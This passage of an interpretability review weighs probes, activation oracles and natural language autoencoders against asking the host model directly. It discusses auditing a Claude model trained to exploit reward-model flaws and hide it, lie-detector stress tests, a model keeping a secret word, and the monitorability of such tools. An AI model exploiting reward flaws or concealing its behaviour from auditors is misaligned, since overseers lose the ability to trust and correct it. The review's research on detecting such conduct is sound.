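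Orgad and colleagues found something similar when they trained probes to predict what kind of answers a model would give if sampled repeatedly. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong one. The probes were much better at detecting that a model had no settled answer than at detecting that its settled answer was wrong.

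### The probes' leads over the strongest host scores

The table compares the probes with the strongest host score that each study reports. The last column lists an important comparison that is missing:

| Study | Strongest host score | Probe's lead | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Answers with a shifted threshold | 4 points of accuracy | Solved examples in the prompt |
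| *Cognitive Dissonance* | Fine-tuned GPT2-XL | −6.9% to +1.7% in accuracy | Recalibrated original model |
| *Inside-Out* | P(True) | 14% to 57% in K, relative | Host scores fitted to the same labels |
| Orgad and colleagues, TriviaQA | Lowest token score in the answer | 0.04 to 0.10 in AUROC | Host scores fitted to the same labels |
| Cheang and colleagues, unassociated errors | Answer probability | 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC | P(True) |
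| Cheang and colleagues, associated errors | Answer probability | 0.17 to 0.20 in AUROC | P(True) |
| Servedio and colleagues, generated answers | None reported | Unknown | Any host score |

Across the studies, a trained probe usually predicts correctness better than a single untrained score from the model itself, but its success depends heavily on the kind of error and the kind of task. Much of what the probes detect is whether the model has a settled answer, and a good part of that can already be read from the model's token probabilities.

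None of these studies shows that a probe keeps a large lead once the host is given the same labels. Only *Cognitive Dissonance* fine-tuned the host on them for comparison, and the host beat the probe on the two datasets where fine-tuning seems to have worked, though fine-tuning may also have taught it new things. A probe's lead also depends on how the host is scored. The large leads that Armstrong and colleagues first reported on ARC-Challenge and MMLU were over cloze scoring, which underestimates many models on those benchmarks.

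*Inside-Out* remains the best evidence for hidden knowledge, because it compares answers to the same question and its probe beats P(True) in every case. For a more decisive test, a researcher could use the same 2,000 questions to fit a regression on the three external scores and simple features of the answer's text, then measure how much K improves when the probe's score is added. If most of the 40% gap remained, it would be hard to attribute to labels or wording.

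## Decoders that are language models themselves

A linear probe tests for a single property, which the researcher chooses before training it. A verbalizer is a decoder that is itself a language model, so it can answer many questions about the host's activations or describe them in words. This makes verbalizers attractive for auditing, where researchers often don't know in advance what to look for. But a verbalizer has billions of weights and has learned a great deal in its own training, so it is harder to tell whether a correct answer came from the host or from the verbalizer itself.

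### How activations become words

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a copy of the host as a decoder that answers questions about the host's activations. The researchers used another model to write instructions, dialogues that follow them, and questions about the dialogues. Suppose the instruction is to talk like a pirate and the user asks what color the sky is. The host processes both, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15. The decoder receives these activations at its input layer, where word vectors would normally go, along with a question about how the assistant will speak. Training raises the probability of the answer "Like a pirate".

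In some examples, Pan and colleagues left out the activations from the instruction, because the decoder could have read the instruction's words back from them. The activations from the user's question still contain some information about the instruction, because the host attends to the instruction when it processes the question. The full dataset has 16,732 examples.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers of this kind on a more diverse set of tasks. An activation oracle is also a fine-tuned copy of the host. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a set-up in which the oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each token of the host's text, and each placeholder receives that token's activation. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post by researchers who tested the released oracles,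 the task in about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples is to give words that come before or after a given position in the text.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the host together. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimizes

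L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

and the usual measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before this training, both models learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The summaries alone bring the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

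Nothing in L rewards a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text, though these claims usually fit its theme.

### Four comparisons

A verbalizer can answer correctly without revealing anything about the host except what the host's input was. In text inversion, the verbalizer recovers words of the input from the host's activations and works out the answer from those words. For example, if the host's input includes "LeBron James" and the question is which sport he plays, a verbalizer that recovers the name can answer "basketball" from its own training, whether or not the host's activations encoded the sport.

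Four comparisons help to separate these possibilities:

| Comparison | What it receives | What a tie with the verbalizer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Host asked directly | Text and question | The host can already express the answer |
| Verbalizer without activations | Text and question | The text and the verbalizer's training are enough |
| Verbalizer with neither | Question only | The question gives the answer away, or the verbalizer already knew it |
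| Outside guess | Problem and the host's final output | The description could be a plausible story made up afterwards |

The first two can give different results even when the verbalizer began as a copy of the host. Training teaches the verbalizer to answer in a certain style and may make it more likely to discuss topics that the host avoids, so it could beat the host without using any activations.

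A verbalizer's answers depend on the prompt, as host scores do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering verbalizers and found that simple rewordings of the question moved the verbalizers' scores up or down by about 10%.

The outside guess matters most when a verbalizer describes how the host reached its answer. A person or language model that knows a math problem and the host's answer can often make up plausible steps between them.

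*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point with a formal definition, under which a monitor that reads activations can only outperform one that reads the transcript if the activations support an account of the host that the input doesn't. This can happen, for example, when researchers have fine-tuned a secret into the host.

### When the text is enough

Pan and colleagues tested their decoder on questions like the one about LeBron James. Averaged over six kinds of facts, it was 32.2 points more accurate than linear probes and 38.2 points more accurate than Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training. But a linear probe has to learn from its labels which activations go with which sport, while the decoder is a copy of Llama and can already answer what sport LeBron James plays. Its lead over the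 probe could therefore come from facts stored in its own weights.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, added the missing comparison. They gave the original model the text and the question, with no activations. The host, the verbalizer and this baseline all started from the same weights, so the baseline amounts to asking the host directly. These are the average accuracies over the same six kinds of facts:

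| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Model given the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

If anything, the scoring favored the verbalizers. An answer counted as correct only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalized the longer replies of an ordinary chat model. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of those outputs was right.

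Despite the overall tie for Llama, the decoder did better on athletes' sports (0.84 compared with 0.76) and worse on which country a food comes from (0.45 compared with 0.58). So we can't rule out that the activations help with some kinds of facts, but the benchmark as a whole doesn't require them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether text inversion could account for the decoder's score. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's layer-15 activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy averaged 0.64 on the six kinds of facts, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. Reconstructing the text would therefore be enough to reach the decoder's score, though this doesn't prove that the decoder does so internally.

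### Facts that only the host has learned

To test whether a verbalizer reports the host's knowledge or its own, Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favorite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the host on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not train the verbalizer on these texts. In the first version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes matched what one might guess from the names. The LatentQA decoder got the country right 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given only the text.

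The decoder's apparent gain from the activations disappeared when Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and trained another host on the result. The decoder got 3% of the countries right and the text-only model 2%. The decoder's answers from this second host's activations matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the host had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names. Its advantage in the first version may reflect its concise answers, since Li and colleagues note that longer replies lowered the text-only model's score. In a third version with made-up names and attributes, the decoder, Patchscopes and the text-only model all scored zero on every attribute.

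These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because a host can store a fact in its weights without the fact appearing in the activations that the verbalizer reads. Those activations may have contained little for a verbalizer to find. In a larger set of invented people, a linear probe on the host's activations averaged only 25% accuracy, while random guessing would score at least 10% because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

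Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a reversed experiment, where they trained only the verbalizer on the invented facts. A verbalizer that reported only information from the host should have scored close to zero, but the LatentQA decoder averaged 27%, compared with 24% when both models had been trained on the facts.

Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on questions that the host and the verbalizer would answer differently. If adding the host's activations changes the verbalizer's answer to the host's, that would be good evidence that the verbalizer is reading those activations.

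Pan and colleagues told the host model to pretend to be a famous person and gave their decoder only the activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 saw the messages and the host's replies, but not the instruction. The decoder identified the person more often than GPT-4 did, by 2.7 points on a varied list of 25 people and by 18.7 points when all 25 were scientists. In one dialogue, the host's reply mentioned codebreaking, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and the decoder correctly identified Shannon.

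The visible text wasn't enough here, so the activations must have helped. But the information they revealed was part of the host's input, so anyone with the full prompt could read it. Pan and colleagues also compared a trained decoder with a GPT-4 that had not been trained for the task. They did not report what the host answers when asked who it is pretending to be.

### Text inversion in activation oracles

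*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the blog post on oracles, reports three tasks in which recovering nearby text doesn't help. The researchers used the oracles released for Qwen3 models.

In the first, the host read an arithmetic problem and the oracle had to predict the answer before the host wrote anything. The oracle mostly gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, for problems whose answers included −8,369 and 138. The researchers scored only the oracle's written answers, and note that the right number may have been among its other likely outputs.

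The second task used about 200 prompts on which a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the host's answer. The host's written reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for distinguishing these responses from uninfluenced ones was at most 0.60, even when it had the activations from the whole response. A trained probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so this doesn't show that the activations contained a usable signal.

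In the third, the host worked on logic and math puzzles, some of which lacked necessary information. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", in the host's responses to complete puzzles. They inserted the same phrases into its responses to the incomplete versions, so that only the context differed. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict in both contexts on whether information was missing. It never correctly identified what was missing. A probe trained on these activations would help to show whether they encoded the difference between complete and incomplete puzzles.

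The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course. About 10% of its answers at 2,300 such points were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In 15 cases, they then put a different mistake in the earlier reasoning but kept the words at the point of reading the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of these, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

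The researchers also tested an oracle without activations on topics that Chinese models censor. Across three topics, it detected censorship in seven of nine checks, compared with five of nine when it had the host's activations. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation also scored five of nine. The sample is tiny, but these results are a good reason to run an oracle without activations as a control. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen and already knew the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it more willing to discuss them.

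One test gives much better evidence that oracles can read activations. The researchers added a vector for "pirate" to the host's activations, weakly enough that its reply barely changed. A language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle answered that the host was contemplating "the mysteries of the sea". The text contained no hint of pirates, so neither text inversion nor general knowledge can easily explain the oracle's answer. Oracles may do well on models with implanted secrets partly for the same reason, if fine-tuning adds a similarly distinctive signal.

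### Better answers from descriptions than from the text

The best case for preferring verbalizers to the host's own answers comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to classify the age group of a blog's author (three groups), the period in which a book was written (three periods), and the native language of someone writing an essay in English (nine languages). They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

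Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen answer questions about a document's attributes, once from the document and once from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations on it. They tried 32 wordings of the question for each attribute, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, so a single bad prompt is unlikely to have caused the difference. A verbalizer's more convenient answer style can't explain it either, because the same untuned model answered both times.

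They also gave the documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The documents therefore contained the relevant clues, but Qwen failed to use them when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing call the attributes latent knowledge for Qwen. They suggest that inferring a writer's background helps a model predict the next word, but that its training as an assistant probably hasn't taught it to report such inferences.

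The experiment does not show whether Qwen or the verbalizer made the inference. The verbalizer began as a copy of Qwen. Before reinforcement learning, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, described the features that matter most for predicting a text, and the verbalizer trained on these descriptions for five positions in each of 100,000 documents. The verbalizer may have learned to recover part of the text from an activation and point out clues that Qwen misses.

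Qwen also received much more text in the second condition. The autoencoder wrote eight descriptions at each of several positions, for a total of 64 descriptions for a blog post, 40 for an essay and 32 for a book excerpt. Qwen could use these like repeated samples and pick the most consistent answer. In the other condition, it had to answer directly from the document.

A fairer test would train another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of descriptions from the text alone. If Qwen did equally well with these descriptions, the gain would come from the training and the extra writing. If it still did better with the autoencoder's descriptions, the case for latent knowledge would be much stronger. Giving Qwen some labeled examples, or correcting its answers for a preference for certain classes, would also help.

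A high reconstruction score wouldn't settle the question either. Bazzani and Mossing trained an autoencoder on activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions quoted an average run of 11.2 tokens from the text. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full autoencoder. A short quotation could therefore provide most of that score. The standard autoencoder quoted much less, averaging 2.8 tokens.

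### Made-up working in competition mathematics

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether autoencoders can reveal how a model solves a math problem when it has to answer immediately, so that any intermediate steps must take place in its activations. On about 900 competition problems, they used the publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to describe the activation just before the answer. They concluded that the descriptions "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal the reasoning.

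In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But a verbalizer that had recovered the problem and guessed the answer could have filled in the rest. Hu and Greenblatt found that real descriptions reconstructed the activations no better than one could by making up the working from the problem and the output.

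Wrong answers should be more revealing, because the correct method doesn't lead to them. Gemma got 763 problems wrong, but only two of the descriptions clearly indicated the mistake. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest.

Even this doesn't require access to the activations. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer. When Hu and Greenblatt asked Gemma to make up descriptions from the same information, three out of ten mentioned Carmichael numbers.

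They also tried to correct mistakes by editing the descriptions. They converted the original and edited descriptions back to activations and added the difference to Gemma's own activation. This fixed 11 of 65 answers, but adding the difference from another problem, chosen at random, fixed 10. The edits therefore seem to have worked mainly by disturbing the model enough to change its answer.

Hu and Greenblatt propose a way to measure how convincing a description is. One could have a model guess N descriptions from the problem and the output, keep the one that best reconstructs the activation, and see how large N must be to match the real verbalizer. The larger N is, the harder it is to dismiss the verbalizer's description as a guess, provided its wording doesn't encode hidden information.

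### The developers' own comparisons

In the original oracle paper, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues compared oracles with other interpretability methods and concluded that oracles match or exceed the best of them on auditing benchmarks. This shows that oracles are competitive tools for reading activations, but not that they improve on the host's answers or a reading of the text. The paper's tests on unfamiliar tasks mostly used models with implanted behaviors or secrets. In one test, a model has learned to keep a word secret, so the word appears nowhere in the conversation and the model won't reveal it when asked.

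Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all their standard tests of autoencoders, which they use to compare autoencoders with each other. They also discuss asking the host directly, for example whether it thinks it is being tested. In their view, a follow-up question lets the host draw conclusions it hadn't reached earlier, and a deceptive model might lie. A verbalizer that receives one activation has less opportunity to make new inferences, though they accept that it could still make some.

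Their auditing experiment shows why the verbalizer's own knowledge matters. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data. But the verbalizer was initialized from the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the flaws. Feeding it activations from an unaltered model would show how often it mentions reward models anyway. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, although they did mention some of the specific flaws, which is some evidence that the activations matter.

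In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Karvonen, largely accept the criticism of oracles. They agree that oracles hallucinate and give vague answers, and that text inversion makes them hard to evaluate. They changed the training data, gave the oracle activations from more layers and improved how it receives them. They describe the gains in capability as marginal but say the oracles became much easier to use. They also released a set of tests for future versions.

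Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran the most direct test of whether verbalizers add anything to the text. When Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min), it gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the parameters to a and b reduced this to one in 30. Karvonen and colleagues collected 1,294 claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change Gemma's behavior, some true and some false. Another model then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with the option of querying a verbalizer. The AUROCs were:

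| Model making the prediction | Transcript only | With oracle | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 |

None of the predictors showed a conditional gain over the transcript, although the descriptions contained some relevant information. On a subset of the claims, the frequency of supporting clues in the autoencoder's output had an AUROC of 0.60. The transcript-only prediction had an AUROC of 0.77, and adding the clue frequency raised it by only 0.001.

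The predictors were much more capable than Gemma, so they may have already inferred most of what could be learned from the transcript. A weaker predictor might benefit more, as Qwen did in the experiment by Bazzani and Mossing. The task is also demanding, because an activation may record that the parameters are called max and min and that the model is describing a range, but not that the names caused the description. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the right cause for only 0.6% of the true claims that Karvonen and colleagues examined.

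Karvonen and colleagues also checked four explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with autoencoders, including one for why Claude had answered an English prompt in Russian. Given only a description of each behavior, older Claude models included the same cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it is harder to tell which of several plausible explanations is right, and the verbalizers didn't help with that on their test.

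## What a gain, a tie or a loss says about internal representation

A decoder can beat, match or fall short of its host model, and each result has several possible explanations. The table lists the main explanations, with tests that help tell them apart.

| Result | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | The decoder works out the answer itself | Use a simpler decoder, fewer labels or a control task |
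| Gain | The decoder detects how hard the question is | Train a probe on another model's activations |
| Gain | The decoder reads something that usually accompanies the label | Test it on cases where the two come apart |
| Gain | The host has information that it doesn't express | Rule out the other explanations and try stronger host scores |
| Tie | The decoder reads the answer the host is about to give | Look for truth among items that get the same answer from the host |
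| Loss | The decoder is weak, reads the wrong layer or had too few labels | Train the same decoder to predict the host's answer |

### Explanations for a gain

A decoder with enough capacity may solve the task itself and use the activations only as a convenient form of the input. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes such a probe as having "learned the task", and argues that researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity, because a framework that ignores the trade-off is easy to game. Even a linear probe can do part of the computation. In the number comparisons of Yuchi and colleagues, it could have subtracted one logarithm from the other. A gain is harder to attribute to the decoder when the decoder is simple and trained on few labels.

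A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements also can't distinguish truth from whatever accompanies it in the training data, such as sounding plausible. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the two by having three models answer as characters, such as a conspiracy theorist, who deny well-known facts. They tested eight published probes on 8,916 of these responses after human review. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. When the prompts differ, a probe may succeed only by detecting the persona.

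One plausible explanation for some gains is that the model has information it doesn't express. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to respond incorrectly to factual statements. A direction fitted to truth labels in its activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, while Gemma's own answers were right for 40% of 800 statements. Gemma answered "True" to 710 of the 800, so its probabilities may have ranked the statements better than its answers suggest. Still, we would expect a gap between its activations and its answers, because the instruction was to respond incorrectly.

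### Probes on other models' activations

Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly may largely be detecting how difficult the question is. A peer-model probe tests for this. For example, to predict whether Qwen will get a question right, one probe reads Qwen's activations on the question (a self-probe) and another reads Llama's. Llama has no access to Qwen's internal states, so if the two probes do equally well, the self-probe's success is no evidence that Qwen's activations contain information about its own correctness that other models' activations lack.

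Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They also trained probes on a sentence-embedding model, which doesn't answer questions itself. In the main analysis, the probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the question, and small neural networks gave similar results. The researchers averaged AUROC over layers and subtracted the best external probe's score from the self-probe's. The three factual datasets were Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotPotQA, and the two mathematical ones were MATH and GSM1K. The table gives the range of differences across datasets:

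| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Math, all questions | Math, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probe had an advantage, and only on factual questions. Gemma's activations were usually also the best external source for predicting the other models' correctness, so the self-probe's advantage may come from better representations of the questions rather than from information about Gemma itself.

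Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private knowledge. On the factual datasets, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions. Activations that predict Gemma's success therefore also predict Qwen's fairly well, even if they contain nothing about Qwen. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions because the two models' labels are opposites there, so a probe could have predicted Gemma's success and reversed the answer to get Qwen's.

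On these disagreements, the self-probe had a significant advantage in all nine factual comparisons and none in mathematics. The factual gap was near zero in the early layers and began to grow at about the tenth to fifteenth layer. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model as another external source, seven of the nine factual advantages remained significant. They suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model can retrieve from memory, while success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model. The evidence for GSM1K is limited because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

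The self-probes' advantage on factual questions is real but small. The reported differences and percentages imply that their AUROCs fell from 0.74–0.80 on all questions to 0.50–0.57 on those that only one of the two models answered correctly. For Gemma on HotPotQA, the self-probe scored about 0.50 and the best external probe about 0.48. Using only these questions also puts the external probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the model it reads will succeed now predicts that the other model will fail. The gap is still evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, since two probes that read only the question's difficulty should tie. But it doesn't show that a self-probe can predict which of two models will be right.

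Much of the probes' ordinary signal comes from the topic of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

Comparing a self-probe with probes on peer models tests whether the information is private, meaning specific to the host. Testing whether it is also hidden, meaning absent from the host's output, requires a comparison with a score taken from that output, such as P(True). A self-probe could beat every peer probe and still only tie with P(True), because the host's answer probabilities are also specific to it. *Masked by Consensus* doesn't compare its probes with the host's output, so its factual result supports a claim about private information but not about hidden information.

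### Truth or the coming answer

When a decoder only ties with the host model, it may be reading the answer the host is about to give, as Kazei's refusal probe apparently did. This can be impossible to detect if the host answers every training question correctly, because the labels then match both the true answers and the host's answers.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this aliasing. It studies models that answer truthfully with an "ally" and falsely with a "rival". A probe fitted only on the truthful contexts failed in the others, but one fitted on a mixture of both recovered the truth perfectly. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then left it unchanged. The probe's output moved with the answer the model kept after the user replied, so it seems to follow the model's position at least in part.

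Models often mention several candidate answers while reasoning. A probe placed just before one of them may detect only that the model is about to write it, not which answer the model will finally give. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends training a second probe at the same position to predict the coming mention, then checking whether the final answer can still be decoded.

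Items that the language model gets wrong can show whether a decoder follows the truth or copies the model's answer. On true-or-false questions, a decoder that follows the truth gets these items right, while one that copies the model gets them all wrong. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the direction separated true from false statements far better than Gemma's answers did, so it followed the truth.

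### Why errors alone make a biased test

Testing only on the host's errors creates a new problem, because the host then scores 0% by construction and any decoder that sometimes disagrees with it will look better. Consider 500 true and 500 false statements, and a host that is right about 80% of each. It calls 500 statements true, of which 400 really are. The last two columns give the share of those 500 that each decoder also calls true:

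| Decoder | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the host's 200 errors | Accepts, of the 400 true | Accepts, of the 100 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the host | 80% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with a random fifth of its answers reversed | 68% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Detector that is 80% accurate whatever the host says | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

On the examples the host gets wrong, a coin toss scores 50 points higher than the host. The damaged copy scores 20 points higher, although it is less accurate overall and contains no information that the host lacks.

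The last two columns give a better test. They compare statements to which the host gave the same answer, so that answer can't distinguish them, and they include both the host's successes and its errors. Only the detector accepts true statements more often than false ones. A decoder could still pass by reading the host's confidence, since hosts tend to be less sure when they are wrong. The conditional gain accounts for this by including the host's log-probabilities in the baseline. Another option is to select the items on which the host is most confident, because this doesn't fix the host's score in advance.

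The same bias affects experiments that try to correct a model's mistakes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) looked at questions that three models had answered wrongly but then answered correctly in at least one of five further samples. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Because every answer started out wrong, any disturbance could only raise the number of correct answers. This is probably also why Hu and Greenblatt's edited descriptions fixed hardly more mistakes than random edits did.

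Sorting errors by whether the model "knows" the answer adds further noise. If a model answers a question correctly 15% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all five samples will be wrong and the question will be counted as one the model can't answer.

Errors are still worth studying if the model being probed has a fair chance at the task. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to predict which questions a model had answered wrongly but could have answered correctly. They compared the probe with the entropy of the model's first answer token, which measures the model's uncertainty. The probe did better for two of the three models. It was no better than entropy for any of them at distinguishing errors that the model repeated across samples from errors that it didn't.

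### What a loss leaves open

A probe that scores below the language model's own predictions may have missed information that is present in the model. It has certainly done so at the final layer if the model's score is the difference between two answer logits, because that difference is itself a linear probe.

The type of probe can matter a great deal. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions computed from the same activations on TruthfulQA and a set of reviews. The difference between the two classes' average activations had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Adjusting it for how much the activations vary within each class raised this to between 0.96 and 0.98. Armstrong and colleagues also used a difference of averages, computed from 50 questions. Its losses to lettered scoring in all 36 comparisons therefore show the limits of such a simple direction, not that the activations lacked the information.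 With so few labels, the adjustment would be hard to estimate.

Overfitting can also turn a potential gain into a loss. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), an unregularised linear probe on Llama-2-7B had a squared error of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on new data. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, had errors of 0.27 and 0.28.

Sometimes a probe doesn't train properly, as happened with the imminent-mention probes in one setting of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. The paper treats this as a failure of the reading method, not as evidence that the information is absent. A useful check is to train the same kind of probe, at the same position and with the same number of labels, to predict the host's answer. If that probe fails just before the host answers, probes of this kind are too weak for their failure to predict truth to mean much. Plotting accuracy against the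 number of labels also helps, since a curve that is still rising suggests that more labels would close the gap. Even after these checks, a loss shows only that the kinds of decoder tested don't find the information.

### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

Even a gain that passes every check doesn't show that the model uses the information the decoder reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task, but probes could still read it from the models' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. For models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the range was 80% to 83%.

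Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went on to test use directly, by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are some of their results:

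| Property | Probe | Most common label | Words, original | Words, property removed | Words, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's word predictions depended heavily on information about parts of speech. The probe for the start of a phrase was about 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did not make BERT's word predictions worse. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing a property affected those predictions.

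The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a random removal of that size lowered accuracy nearly as much. The phrase result also depends on whether the word to be predicted is hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random removals did. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) finds that two newer removal techniques are better than the original one at revealing which properties a model depends on.

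Some internal signals do affect behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They computed a direction from 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it wasn't. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of new questions, and steering towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%. They had chosen those 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly encode the decision to abstain. But GPT-4o's confidence, measured when it had no option to abstain, predicted which questions it declined once it had that option, and did so much better than the questions' difficulty or wording.

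A causal test that finds no effect is as hard to interpret as a probe that loses. *Pretty Linear Liars* reports that intervening on Llama-2-7B along the unregularised probe's direction had no effect, while the ridge probe's direction had nearly as much effect as one trained specifically for intervention. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe for truthfulness gave a poor steering direction, which moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the average difference did when both disturbed unrelated text equally. A researcher who steered only with the probe's direction could wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of the information.

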